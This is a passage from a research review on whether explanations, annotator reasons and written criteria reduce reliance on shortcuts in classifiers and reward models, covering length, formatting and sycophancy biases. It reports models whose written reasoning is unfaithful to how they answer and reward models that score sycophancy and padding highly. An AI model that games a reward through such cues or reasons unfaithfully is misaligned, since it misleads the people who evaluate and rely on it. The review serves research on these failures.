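Any extra text might also help, regardless of its content. Ludan and colleagues tested this by giving each example an explanation from another example with the same label. Across three cues on CREAK and e-SNLI, the original explanations raised accuracy by about 10.3 points on average and the mismatched ones by about 2.9, so roughly a quarter of the benefit did not require an explanation that fit the input. They guess that the extra task distracted the model from the cue, but they did not test this.

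Explanations written by a language model also helped. Ludan and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten human examples and had it write the remaining explanations, providing the correct label each time. Training on these explanations raised average accuracy by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human ones. Annotators' foresight therefore probably doesn't explain the protection. It apparently came from sensible content about the case, which GPT-3 had learned from other text before it was given the skewed labels.

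A language model that already associates a cue with a label could write that association into its explanations. Planted cues don't test for this because the model writing the explanations doesn't already associate them with a label. Explanations can also be too poor to help. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) considers small models trained on reasoning written by larger models. Some of this reasoning does not support the answer or adds nothing to it, and the paper argues that the small models then learn spurious links between question and answer.

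### When explanations increased reliance on shortcuts

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, reached a much less favourable result. They trained more than 700 models, some with human explanations and some without, to judge whether one sentence follows from another or to answer commonsense questions. They used shortcuts already in the data instead of planting cues. In the sentence task, for example, "sleeping" and "nobody" often appear with the label "contradiction", and sentence pairs that share many words are often labelled "entailment".

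To measure reliance on these shortcuts, they selected test examples where the cues point to the wrong answer. They also used two outside test sets: HANS, which targets superficial similarities between the sentences, and a set of sentences that people had edited to change the right label. With little training data, explanations made most of the models more robust on the sentence task. For BART-large, a mid-sized model, training on 1,000 examples with explanations raised accuracy on the misleading test examples from 73.8% to 75.8%. With more data, explanations tended to increase reliance on shortcuts on several measures, though not for BART-large. Results on commonsense questions were more mixed, but explanations again tended to make the smaller models less robust when they had the most data.

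The designs differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Ludan and colleagues | Ross, Peters and Marasović |
|---|---|---|
| Order of output | Explanation, then label | Label, then explanation |
| Shortcuts | One planted cue, usually perfect | Many natural cues, all imperfect |
| Largest model | 175 billion parameters | 774 million parameters |
| Training examples | 1,000, sometimes 4,000 | 1,000 to 100,000 |

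The order of output may be the most important difference. If the label comes first, the model chooses it before generating an explanation, so explanations can reduce its reliance on the cue only by changing what it learns in training. Ross, Peters and Marasović put the label first because earlier work had found that this order gave better accuracy after fine-tuning.

Ross, Peters and Marasović generally found that larger models within each family benefited more from explanations. Ludan and colleagues also trained smaller models to write an explanation before answering, and got poor results, because a model that writes bad explanations has only a poor alternative to the cue. BART-base scored 85.6% on e-SNLI without a planted cue, but only 46.2% when it had to write an explanation first. In the smallest version of GPT-3, with 2.7 billion parameters, explanations raised accuracy under planted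 cues by only 1.8 points on average.

The strength of the shortcuts supports the same conclusion, because natural cues that predict the label imperfectly resemble the weaker correlations in the embedding-cluster experiment, where explanations lowered accuracy even for the largest GPT-3.

More data can increase the benefit of explanations. When Ludan and colleagues raised the number of examples from 1,000 to 4,000 with a perfect cue on e-SNLI, the advantage of explanations grew from 18 to 29 points. If a cue has no exceptions, every extra example reinforces it. If the cue is imperfect, extra examples include many where it fails, and the labels alone can teach the model not to rely on it. Explanations then add less, while learning to write them still uses some of a small model's capacity. This would reconcile the two findings, but it is a conjecture because neither study varied order, size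 and cue strength separately.

The two studies also differ on whether irrelevant explanations help. With 1,000 examples, Ross, Peters and Marasović found that mismatched explanations lowered BART-large's accuracy on the misleading examples by 2.5 points, whereas proper ones raised it. The exception was HANS, where mismatched explanations did slightly better than proper ones. The kind of explanation also mattered. On commonsense questions, explaining why the correct option was right raised BART-large's overall accuracy by 2.2 points, while explaining why the other options were wrong lowered it by 4.1. Trimming the longer explanations did not remove the difference.

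### Image marks that helped even when they were random

Work on visual question answering, where a model answers written questions about pictures, gives a stronger reason for caution. The usual shortcut is to rely on the question's wording, which alone often predicts the answer in the training data. Researchers had tried to make models look at the picture by training them on the regions that people found relevant, and accuracy rose by 8 to 10 points on test data where the link between wording and answer differed from training. Because annotators had marked only image regions, not wording, this looked like protection against a shortcut they had not named.

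Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated two of these methods with irrelevant or random marks in place of the human ones. The baseline model scored 40.1% on the test with changed answers. Human marks raised this to 48.2% with one method and 49.1% with the other. Marks on irrelevant regions gave 48.0% and 49.2%, and random marks gave 48.1% and 49.1%. A penalty that used no marks, and pushed the scores of all answers towards zero on 1% of the training data, gave 48.9%.

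Shrestha and colleagues attribute this to regularisation, meaning that the extra training task stopped the model from fitting the training data so closely. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to between 70% and 76% with the two methods, partly because the models relied less on the link between wording and answer. On a version of the test where that link still held, human marks lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. The methods weakened the shortcut, but the content of the explanations did not measurably improve accuracy.

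Those results show that the methods made poor use of human marks, not that the marks are useless. *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) trained models to answer correctly from the marked regions alone, to give uncertain answers from unmarked regions alone, to give unmarked regions no weight, and to match human judgements of importance. On computer-generated scenes where the link between wording and answer had changed, this raised accuracy from 36.8% to 43.8%. The best method without human marks reached 39.1%, and training with random marks lowered accuracy to 33.3%. The methods ranked in the same order on two datasets of real photographs, but the gains were smaller.

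Explanations that never mentioned the shortcut in the wording still helped, and this time the benefit depended on their content. It also depended on a training method that made the marked regions sufficient and the unmarked ones irrelevant. The random-mark control is essential in any such test. When Ludan and colleagues ran a comparable control with mismatched explanations, about three quarters of their effect remained.

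### Evidence from newer models

In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested explanations on five later models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They put eight examples in the prompt, with or without explanations, instead of training the models. Human explanations raised GPT-3.5's average accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% across ten test sets, eight of them designed to defeat superficial strategies. But they lowered Llama 2's average from 60.3% to 57.7%, and raised the average for only one of the other three models. Explanations that GPT-3.5 generated when given a few human ones as examples raised the average for all five models, to 69.7% for GPT-3.5 and 63.6% for Llama 2.

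He et al. found that the human explanations led models to copy the input sentences instead of explaining the answer. When they attached explanations to the wrong examples, GPT-3.5 did worse than with no explanations. This supports the view that the content of explanations matters, although the experiment did not measure reliance on any planted cue.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the planted-cue experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026, so the direct evidence comes from GPT-3 and smaller models. Current models write much better explanations, which ought to strengthen the effect. But recent work shows that a model can write out its reasoning and still rely on the shortcut.

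*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) studies models trained on worked arithmetic problems of the form (a − b) × c, in which the model writes the value of a − b before the answer. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever a − b is. On problems with this sort of shortcut, the models were more likely to answer without using the intermediate step. A written explanation therefore can't counteract a cue if the model has learned to answer without using the explanation.

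Another 2026 paper, *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning on a dataset of questions about what other people believe, which could be answered through a shortcut. A language model acting as judge scored the written reasoning before and after training. Out of 10, the score for logical consistency fell from 4.5 to 1.0, while the score for faithfulness rose from 3.2 to 9.8, because a model can take the shortcut in a few words without inventing facts. GPT-3 in the planted-cue experiment had to reproduce sensible explanations during training, and the contrast suggests that this requirement protected it more than simply writing something before the answer.

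## Reward models trained on annotators' reasons or written criteria

The tasks in the planted-cue experiments had right answers, so annotators could usually point to what determined the label. People who choose the better of two answers from a language model often can't, and the reasons they write are less precise. Nvidia has released two large datasets that record such reasons. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, believed theirs was the first open, general-purpose preference dataset with reasons written by people. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, followed it with a dataset of more than 40,000 pairs judged by over 6,400 annotators.

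### What annotators write about their choices

Annotators for the newer dataset rated each answer on five scales, said which answer was better and by how much, and then justified the choice in about 10 to 50 words. In the older dataset, the five scales were helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so length was on the form before anyone wrote a reason.

In a keyword count for the newer dataset, 49.5% of the reasons mentioned coherence, 49.4% correctness and 31.2% verbosity. Annotators therefore mention length fairly often, but the count doesn't separate complaints that an answer rambled from praise for its detail. A model might learn to discount length if trained on the complaints, but would learn to reward it if trained on the praise. The older dataset's five scales did not include layout, so an annotator drawn to bullet points or bold type would have had to mention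 it unprompted.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tested whether training a model on annotators' reasons makes it better at judging answers. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, to read two answers, write the annotator's reason, and then name the better answer. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. The same model scored 90.0 when they trained it to name the better answer without writing a reason, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model scored 91.5. Writing reasons lowered the language model's score by 6.0 points on maths and coding questions and raised it by 2.2 on the hardest chat comparisons.

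This comparison had no planted cue, so it can't show whether the reasons made the model rely less on anything they omitted. RewardBench scores can even hide such reliance. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that the benchmark's correct maths answers put the result in a box, while the incorrect ones put it after a heading, so a judge can gain points from layout alone. Just and colleagues used machine-written reasons, which can't show what human annotators leave out.

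### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

People can be wrong about why they chose something. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts an example from Nisbett and Wilson (1977). People preferred the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings to the leftmost by almost four to one. When explaining their choice, none of them mentioned position, and they cited differences they believed they had seen.

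Position may affect preference labels too. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that the answer annotators read last may have made a stronger impression. If reading order caused the difference, the written reasons are unlikely to reveal it, because annotators probably wouldn't know it had affected them.

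In a later experiment by Johansson and colleagues, which Wu also describes, people chose between two faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and they confidently justified choices they had never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

Wu repeated the experiment with preference labelling. Fifty people recruited online read a prompt, compared two answers and picked the better one. In a fifth of the trials, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, presented it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

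The 91% figure warrants caution. The justification page displayed only one answer, so participants had to remember what they had just read. Many of their choices were probably weakly held, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Some justifications for unreported swaps also matched the answer the person had originally picked, so people had not always lost their original reason. Still, if people can write plausible reasons for choices they did not make, the plausibility of an annotator's reason is weak evidence that it drove the choice.

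If a response's length swayed the annotator but the annotator cites helpfulness, a reward model trained on that reason learns to associate length with helpfulness, which could strengthen the shortcut.

Reasons from language models have a similar weakness. Wu told fifteen models, in a neutral tone, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the false claim when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the first reply contained only the choice, four of the fifteen accepted it significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

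Comparing annotators can help rule out shortcuts that nobody anticipated, if the annotators have different weaknesses. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, assume that each annotator's score depends on some of an answer's underlying features. They prove that, under certain conditions, the data are enough to recover the features that every annotator relies on. If one annotator responds to accuracy and formality, and another to accuracy and humour, the shared feature is accuracy, and nobody has to name formality or humour as a shortcut.

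The proof assumes that no shortcut influences every annotator. If all annotators favour longer answers, length becomes one of the shared features, and nothing in the labels distinguishes it from a real quality. The paper's experiments cover only the easier case, where someone has already identified the shortcut.

Common ways of cleaning data may remove the disagreements this approach needs. For both Nvidia datasets, the researchers kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and discarded pairs where even those differed widely. This filters out careless work, but it also favours tastes the annotators share.

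### Training on the qualities that should count

Written criteria don't have to come from annotators at all. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use lists of desirable qualities to counter shortcuts that nobody has named. Their method, Crome, adds new pairs to an existing preference dataset:

1. For each question, a language model lists the qualities that should determine the score, such as accuracy or relevance.
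2. The language model rewrites existing answers so that one quality gets better or worse and as little else as possible changes. The version with more of the quality counts as the preferred one.
3. The researchers also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each such pair a tie.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original data.

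The rewrites are counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single attribute. If the two versions differ only in accuracy, their length and tone are the same and can't explain which one is preferred.

The ties are meant to teach the model what to ignore. In one of the paper's examples, two answers about a Renaissance comedy are attached to a question about computer cables. Both are useless there, however long or polished they are, so they should get the same score. With Δ for the difference between the two scores, each tie adds this to the training loss:

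tie loss = −½ [log sigmoid(Δ) + log sigmoid(−Δ)]

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.55 when they are three points apart. (The full loss as printed in the paper has an extra minus sign here, which would favour unequal scores.) The tie covers every difference between the two answers, so nobody has to say which ones are irrelevant.

Srivastava and colleagues also prove a theorem about an idealised version of the rewrites. It assumes that each attribute is either present or absent, that the true score depends on only a few qualities, and that each rewrite changes one quality without affecting any spurious attribute. Under these assumptions, the error depends on the number of spurious attributes only through its logarithm. With five real qualities, increasing the number of spurious attributes from 10 to 10,000 would require about 3.4 times as many rewritten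 pairs to keep that part of the error constant.

Real rewrites don't meet these conditions. When the language model improved an answer about global warming for accuracy, it also expanded it, so that pair teaches the model to favour length along with accuracy. The ties are supposed to correct for this, but they leave a gap. Suppose a reward model computes

score = relevance × (quality + length bonus)

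When the question is unrelated to the answers, both answers have almost no relevance, so both score about zero and satisfy the tie. The model can still reward length when an answer is on topic.

The table gives results, in percent, from the version published in 2026. RRM is an earlier method that also pairs questions with answers to other questions but uses no criteria, so the difference between RRM's and Crome's scores roughly measures what the criteria add. The pairwise models compare two answers directly instead of scoring each one. reWordBench tests whether a model still picks the better answer after changes that shouldn't matter, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text.

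| Test | Ordinary reward model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Bradley-Terry | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| RewardBench, pairwise | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| reWordBench, pairwise | 60.0 | 64.7 | 73.1 |
| Better answer is at least 100 tokens shorter, pairwise | 63.5 | 67.7 | 83.2 |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks that criteria can protect against a cue they don't mention, because some of the criteria in effect named length as a fault by listing conciseness. In the global-warming example, the language model listed conciseness as one of the qualities, and the pair built from it teaches the reward model to prefer the shorter version.

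Crome's protection was uneven on reWordBench. It improved accuracy on 21 of the 23 kinds of change, apparently compared with RRM, and the median gain was 5.6 points. Three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, account for more than half of the total gain. Crome did 31 points worse when the test appended code to the text.

Crome did better when it trained on ties as well as the rewrites that taught it what to reward. It beat RRM by 3.5 points on RewardBench without the ties and by 5.4 points with them. Srivastava and colleagues report that the ties also improved robustness. These results fit the warning from Friedrich and colleagues about methods that only reward right reasons.

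The results were also mixed when Srivastava and colleagues trained a language model on preferences labelled by each reward model. With Crome, its answers were only 4% shorter than with the ordinary reward model, but they won more comparisons after a correction for length (59.9% against 52.4%). ODIN, which treats length as a known shortcut and separates it from quality, made the answers 48% shorter, but they won only 41.5% of these comparisons.

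The method assumes that the true score depends only on the question and the answer's real qualities, and that the language model can list those qualities. If a shortcut gets onto the list, the rewrites train the reward model to give higher scores to answers that have it. When Srivastava and colleagues deliberately replaced the listed qualities with emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice, accuracy on RewardBench fell significantly.

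Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model wrote the lists, so the results show what good criteria can do, but not whether annotators would write them. The lists and rewrites from a weaker model, Gemma 3 27B, were also useful, but using them gave 67.9% accuracy on reWordBench, rather than 73.1%.

### A fault the criteria named and the reward still favoured

Criteria can also fail for a cue they do mention. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, started from the constitution in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave. They turned it into 329 items that a language model can score separately, and used 89 of them in their experiments. The reward for an answer is a weighted sum:

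reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₈₉ × score₈₉

The starting weights were those that best predicted how a language model ranked answers under the constitution's guidance. One item was sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It is hard to judge from a single answer because agreement may be sincere. The grader therefore compared the answer with answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and scored how much the substance changed.

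The constitution that guided the rankings discourages sycophancy, so sycophancy should have had a negative weight. Its weight was negative with rankings from GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model, but near zero with those from Qwen3 14B and positive with those from Gemma 3 12B. Gemma's rankings therefore led to a reward for sycophancy.

The positive weight on sycophancy doesn't prove that Gemma's judgements favoured sycophancy itself. A weight in a fitted sum measures what an item adds once the other items are accounted for, so sycophantic answers may have had some other merit that the remaining items missed. A language model trained on the reward would still get a higher reward for answers that score higher on sycophancy. The rankings also came from AI models, so it's unclear whether people working from the same text would produce a positive weight.

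Gaebler and colleagues corrected the weight by hand, adding a penalty for sycophancy. They picked the highest-scoring answer to each training prompt and fine-tuned the models on those answers. They then asked each model to rate the same text out of five, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. Heavier penalties substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The gap also narrowed, but didn't close, for written arguments, a type of text they had left out of training.

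Their more general remedy constrains the signs of the weights during fitting, so that desirable behaviours can't get negative weights and undesirable ones can't get positive weights. The rankings then determine only how much each item matters. This gave similar results and works for every fault on the list without anyone having to spot a wrong sign, but neither remedy works for a fault that has no item on the list.

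A list of items can also block a bias if no item represents it. Gaebler and colleagues biased the labels toward gender-stereotyped job recommendations. Language models trained with ordinary reward models picked up this bias, while those trained with the itemised reward picked up little of it, even without constraints on the signs of the weights. One item measured whether a model treats people differently because of their gender, but no item recorded which gender a recommendation favoured. The weights therefore could not directly express the stereotype, much as the table of attributes that Stammer and colleagues used had no column for a watermark.

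This protection may weaken when a model is trained to score highly. Gaebler and colleagues note that a bias can still enter through listed items that correlate with it, and that training may push a model towards behaviours the list omits. They selected answers from a fixed set, so they did not test what happens when a model can search for new ways to score highly.

### Preferences inherited from the base model

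Some of a reward model's preferences come from the pretrained model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for these preferences by scoring every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had used this method to compare two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variations of "Freedom".

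When the prompt asked for something good, reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships lower. This pattern held across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the prompts. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words.

Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then persisted. In runs with another dataset, mitigating the difference took about 100,000 pairs, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from both others after that many. Another team's models had a marked gap after more than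 630,000 pairs, though their training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities, which may have preserved the bias too.

The labels were identical, so they can't explain the difference between the models, and annotators comparing ordinary answers had no reason to explain a preference for freedom over love. It isn't obvious that either preference is a shortcut, since people could reasonably defend both. Christian and colleagues varied the amount and source of the labels but did not train on explanations, so it is unknown whether training on reasons would reduce an inherited bias faster than training on labels.

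An ordinary shortcut may have the same source. In a separate experiment, Wu randomly swapped half of the labels in a preference dataset, so that they carried no information. A reward model trained on these labels still gave scores that had a correlation of 0.39 with answer length, compared with 0.16 after training on the original labels. The random labels can't have taught the model to prefer longer answers, so it probably started with some tendency to prefer them.

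## Length and formatting bias in reward models

Length and formatting have both affected the scores of widely used reward models, even though any annotator can see how long an answer is and whether it uses bullet points. People who grade writing by machine have known about length bias for decades. If explanations can protect a reward model from any shortcut, these two should be among the easiest cases.

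### Length, from essay grading to reward models

In the 1960s the American education researcher Ellis Page built a program that graded essays, deliberately using length as a stand-in for quality. Like a reward model, it learned to reproduce human judgments of writing from whatever features tracked those judgments. A pupil who knew how the program worked could pad an essay to get a higher grade.

Developers of preference training were also considering length by 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues checked their results for its effect in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*. Over the next three years, several other teams noticed that answers grew longer after preference training. According to *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), most of them dismissed this as a quirk of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used.

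Singhal and colleagues wanted to know how much of the benefit of preference training came from length. They trained reward models on three sets of preference pairs. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question is the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, nobody compared anything, because a language model wrote one answer under a prompt designed to get good answers and another under a prompt designed to get bad ones. Singhal and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model against each reward model. They also trained it with a reward that ignored everything except length:

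reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The WebGPT target is 156 tokens, so an answer of that length scores 1 and a 78-token answer scores 0.5. The win rates in the table are against the model's answers before training.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average answer before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
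| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight answers, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

For the third row, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT, the reward hardly rose within bands, so nearly all of the gain came from answers moving into longer bands.

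The win rates need some care because language models chose the winners in place of people, and such judges may themselves favour length. The last row partly checks for this. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens, more than the 118 from the model trained on length alone, yet had a lower win rate. So the judges weren't responding only to length, and training for length must have improved something else as well. Singhal and colleagues suspect the cause is the penalty that PPO applies when a model drifts far from its starting point. Padding an answer with repetition would incur the penalty, so the model may have lengthened its answers by making them more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, the WebGPT win rate fell to 53% even though the answers grew to 167 tokens.

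Learned reward models do only slightly better than scoring responses by length. This is a weak result for the models, but it also suggests that length is a crude measure of something people want.

The labels favoured length only slightly, with annotators preferring the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs, a correlation of about 0.11 between being longer and being preferred. Yet the reward model's scores for different answers to the same WebGPT question had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues traced this to training, during which the model learned to separate the answers in most pairs only weakly, if at all. The pairs it separated confidently and correctly were mostly ones where annotators preferred the longer answer, and its confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where they preferred the shorter one.

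Length counts as an anticipated shortcut under the dating test, because researchers had used it as a proxy in machine grading for half a century and developers checked for it in 2020. But Singhal and colleagues describe it as a much bigger factor than people had previously thought.

It is less clear what annotators knew. Instructions could not have helped with RLCD, which had no annotators, or with Stack, where people were voting on a website rather than labelling data. Singhal and colleagues don't discuss what the WebGPT annotators were told. On HelpSteer2's verbosity scale, annotators were asked to record length, not to disregard it.

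### Formatting, from leaderboard votes to controlled tests

The evidence on formatting is more recent, and much of it starts with Chatbot Arena, a website that publicly ranks language models by having users compare answers from two models and vote for one. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini ranked near the top despite being a small model, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. Interconnects' commentary *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined individual contests and noted GPT-4o-mini's distinctive lists and line breaks and Claude's readiness to refuse.

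In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the group that ran the site, adjusted the ranking for length and for markdown, which produces bold type, headings and lists. The ranking changed, but LMSYS did not conclude that voters had been wrong, because it considered presentation part of what people prefer. LMArena, as the site's operator was by then called, guessed that emojis and emotional tone might matter as much as layout. Chen, Chiang and Li extended the adjustment to both in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025). They warn that the analysis is observational. Cheerful answers may also be better answers, and an adjustment can't fully separate tone from quality.

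Counterfactual pairs can show whether a judge favors a pattern such as bold type. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used 200 pairs for each pattern it tested. Each pair contained an answer with the pattern and the same answer with only the pattern removed. A judge indifferent to the pattern should pick each version about half the time. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each of four judges picked the version with the pattern.

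| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 |
| FsfairX, an ordinary reward model | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 |
| OffsetBias, made from FsfairX by training against other biases | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 |
| ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 |

OffsetBias is a small natural test of whether protection against some cues extends to others. It targeted several biases, but not formatting. The reward model's preference for bold text shrank but remained strong, and its preference for lists grew.

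Written criteria may give a reward model some protection against cues they don't name. Zhang and colleagues think that scoring content-related qualities separately makes a model less responsive to layout, and ArmoRM, which does this, was close to neutral on lists and emojis. They suggest the same reason for the weaker format differences in UltraFeedback, a dataset whose labels come from GPT-4's average rating for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction-following. None of these criteria mentions layout. But ArmoRM picked the bold version 98% of the time, the highest rate of the four models, so any protection was uneven. The models also differ in their training data, which makes it hard to attribute much of the result to the criteria.

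A reward model can learn a formatting bias from very few examples. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing bold or lists from a version of UltraFeedback, then added a small number of pairs in which the formatted answer won. Without these pairs, the reward model picked the list version 51% of the time. That rose to 71.5% when list pairs made up 0.14% of the data (at most about 100 pairs), and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. When bold pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the model picked the bold version 88% of the time, up from 57.5%.

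An annotator would probably not notice so few pairs. The starting figure for bold was 57.5% of 200 pairs, only just beyond what chance would produce. Because the training data contained no bold, a real excess would have to come from the base model or from some other feature of the data.

Training a language model against such a reward makes the bias worse. Zhang and colleagues found that the language models they trained used more bold and more lists, even with the reward model trained on data without formatting. The effect was stronger when the language model kept producing new answers for scoring during training than when it learned from a fixed set of answers.

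### Comparing reward models with people on the same pairs

A reward model's preference for lists is a mistake only if people don't share it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore collected human judgements on counterfactual pairs for five features, including structure (mostly lists), length, jargon and vagueness. In the vagueness pairs, the vague answer makes many broad claims and the other makes a few specific ones.

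Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other, so any general traces of machine rewriting appear in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset.

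The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time. People liked structure about as much, and the models disagreed with the human majority on fewer than one pair in six. The models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time and disagreed with the majority more often. On jargon and vagueness, they went against the majority on more than half of the pairs. The reward models therefore agreed with people most on structure, the feature for which their preference was most lopsided. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three language models as judges, which differed most from people on length and vagueness.

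Some of this may come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training examples, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained jargon. By the calculation used earlier for the thank-you, those rates alone would give structure a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64 points, and jargon a bonus of 0.18.

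If two answers are otherwise equal, a reward model will always prefer the one with a bonus, even a bonus as small as 0.18. A 54% tendency in the labels can therefore become a near-certain preference on pairs that differ only in jargon. This probably explains part of what Bharadwaj and colleagues observed on the counterfactual pairs, where the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with one strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

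Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people's choices turned against jargon, after slightly favouring it in the training data, because a feature stands out more when it is the only difference between two answers. If that is right, annotators can recognise jargon as a fault and still reward it in ordinary pairs, where the answers also differ in other ways. An explanation written for an ordinary pair would be unlikely to mention jargon.

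The status of formatting under the dating test has to stay open because it is unclear whether anyone warned about it before these measurements. By 2023, Wu and Aji had found in *Style Over Substance* that human and machine judges sometimes rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. This was a warning about style, but it didn't mention bold type or lists. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues still described format biases other than length as largely unexplored, which suggests that no specific warning was widely known, though there could have been an obscure one.

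### Why neither cue is easy to explain away

Even if developers had told every annotator about both cues, it isn't obvious what the annotators should have written. "Ignore length" is bad advice when an answer is longer because it covers more. Singhal and colleagues tried something close to that instruction by balancing the data so that, at each length difference, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT and Stack, the correlation between reward and length disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6% on WebGPT, barely better than guessing, and from 70% to 61.9% on Stack. Some of the loss may come from having fewer pairs to train on. On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the correlation, from 0.67 to 0.62.

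An instruction to discount words that add nothing would be better, but to follow it the reward model has to recognise which words add something, which is most of what it was supposed to learn from the labels.

Formatting poses a further problem because annotators may share the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models by adding training pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to display one of the features. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points on vagueness, 17.1 on jargon and 3.4 on length, but rose on structure from 12.6% to 17.3%. The models had already matched human preferences on structure, so training them against it moved them away from those preferences.

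Whether this counts as a failure depends on how much one trusts the majority's judgment about bullet points. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked participants to pay close attention to content and formatting, which may have encouraged them to count a tidy layout as a merit.

Removing a formatting bias is not hard once someone has decided to target it. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs and penalised any correlation between the quality output and a count of bold words and list markers. The rate at which the model picked bold versions fell from 89% to 50.5%, and the rate for list versions fell from 92.5% to 53%, with little or no loss of accuracy on a standard benchmark. Deleting every pair that contained the patterns reduced the bias about as well, but it discarded 57% of the data, and accuracy on hard chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. The two-output method is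 an exclusion explanation written as code, and someone had to choose which formatting features the code would count.

In one experiment, however, Singhal and colleagues reduced length bias with added pairs that did not refer to length. Each pair set an answer to the question against a good answer to a different question, and the relevant answer was labelled as preferred even if annotators had rejected it in its original pair. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT, from 0.55 to 0.37 on Stack and from 0.67 to 0.43 on RLCD, while accuracy held steady or improved slightly. Crome's ties rest on a similar idea. Putting more emphasis on relevance evidently makes reward models rely less on length.

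The benefit did not carry over reliably to language models trained on the reward. Their answers averaged 139 tokens instead of 230 on WebGPT, barely changed in length on Stack, and became longer on RLCD.

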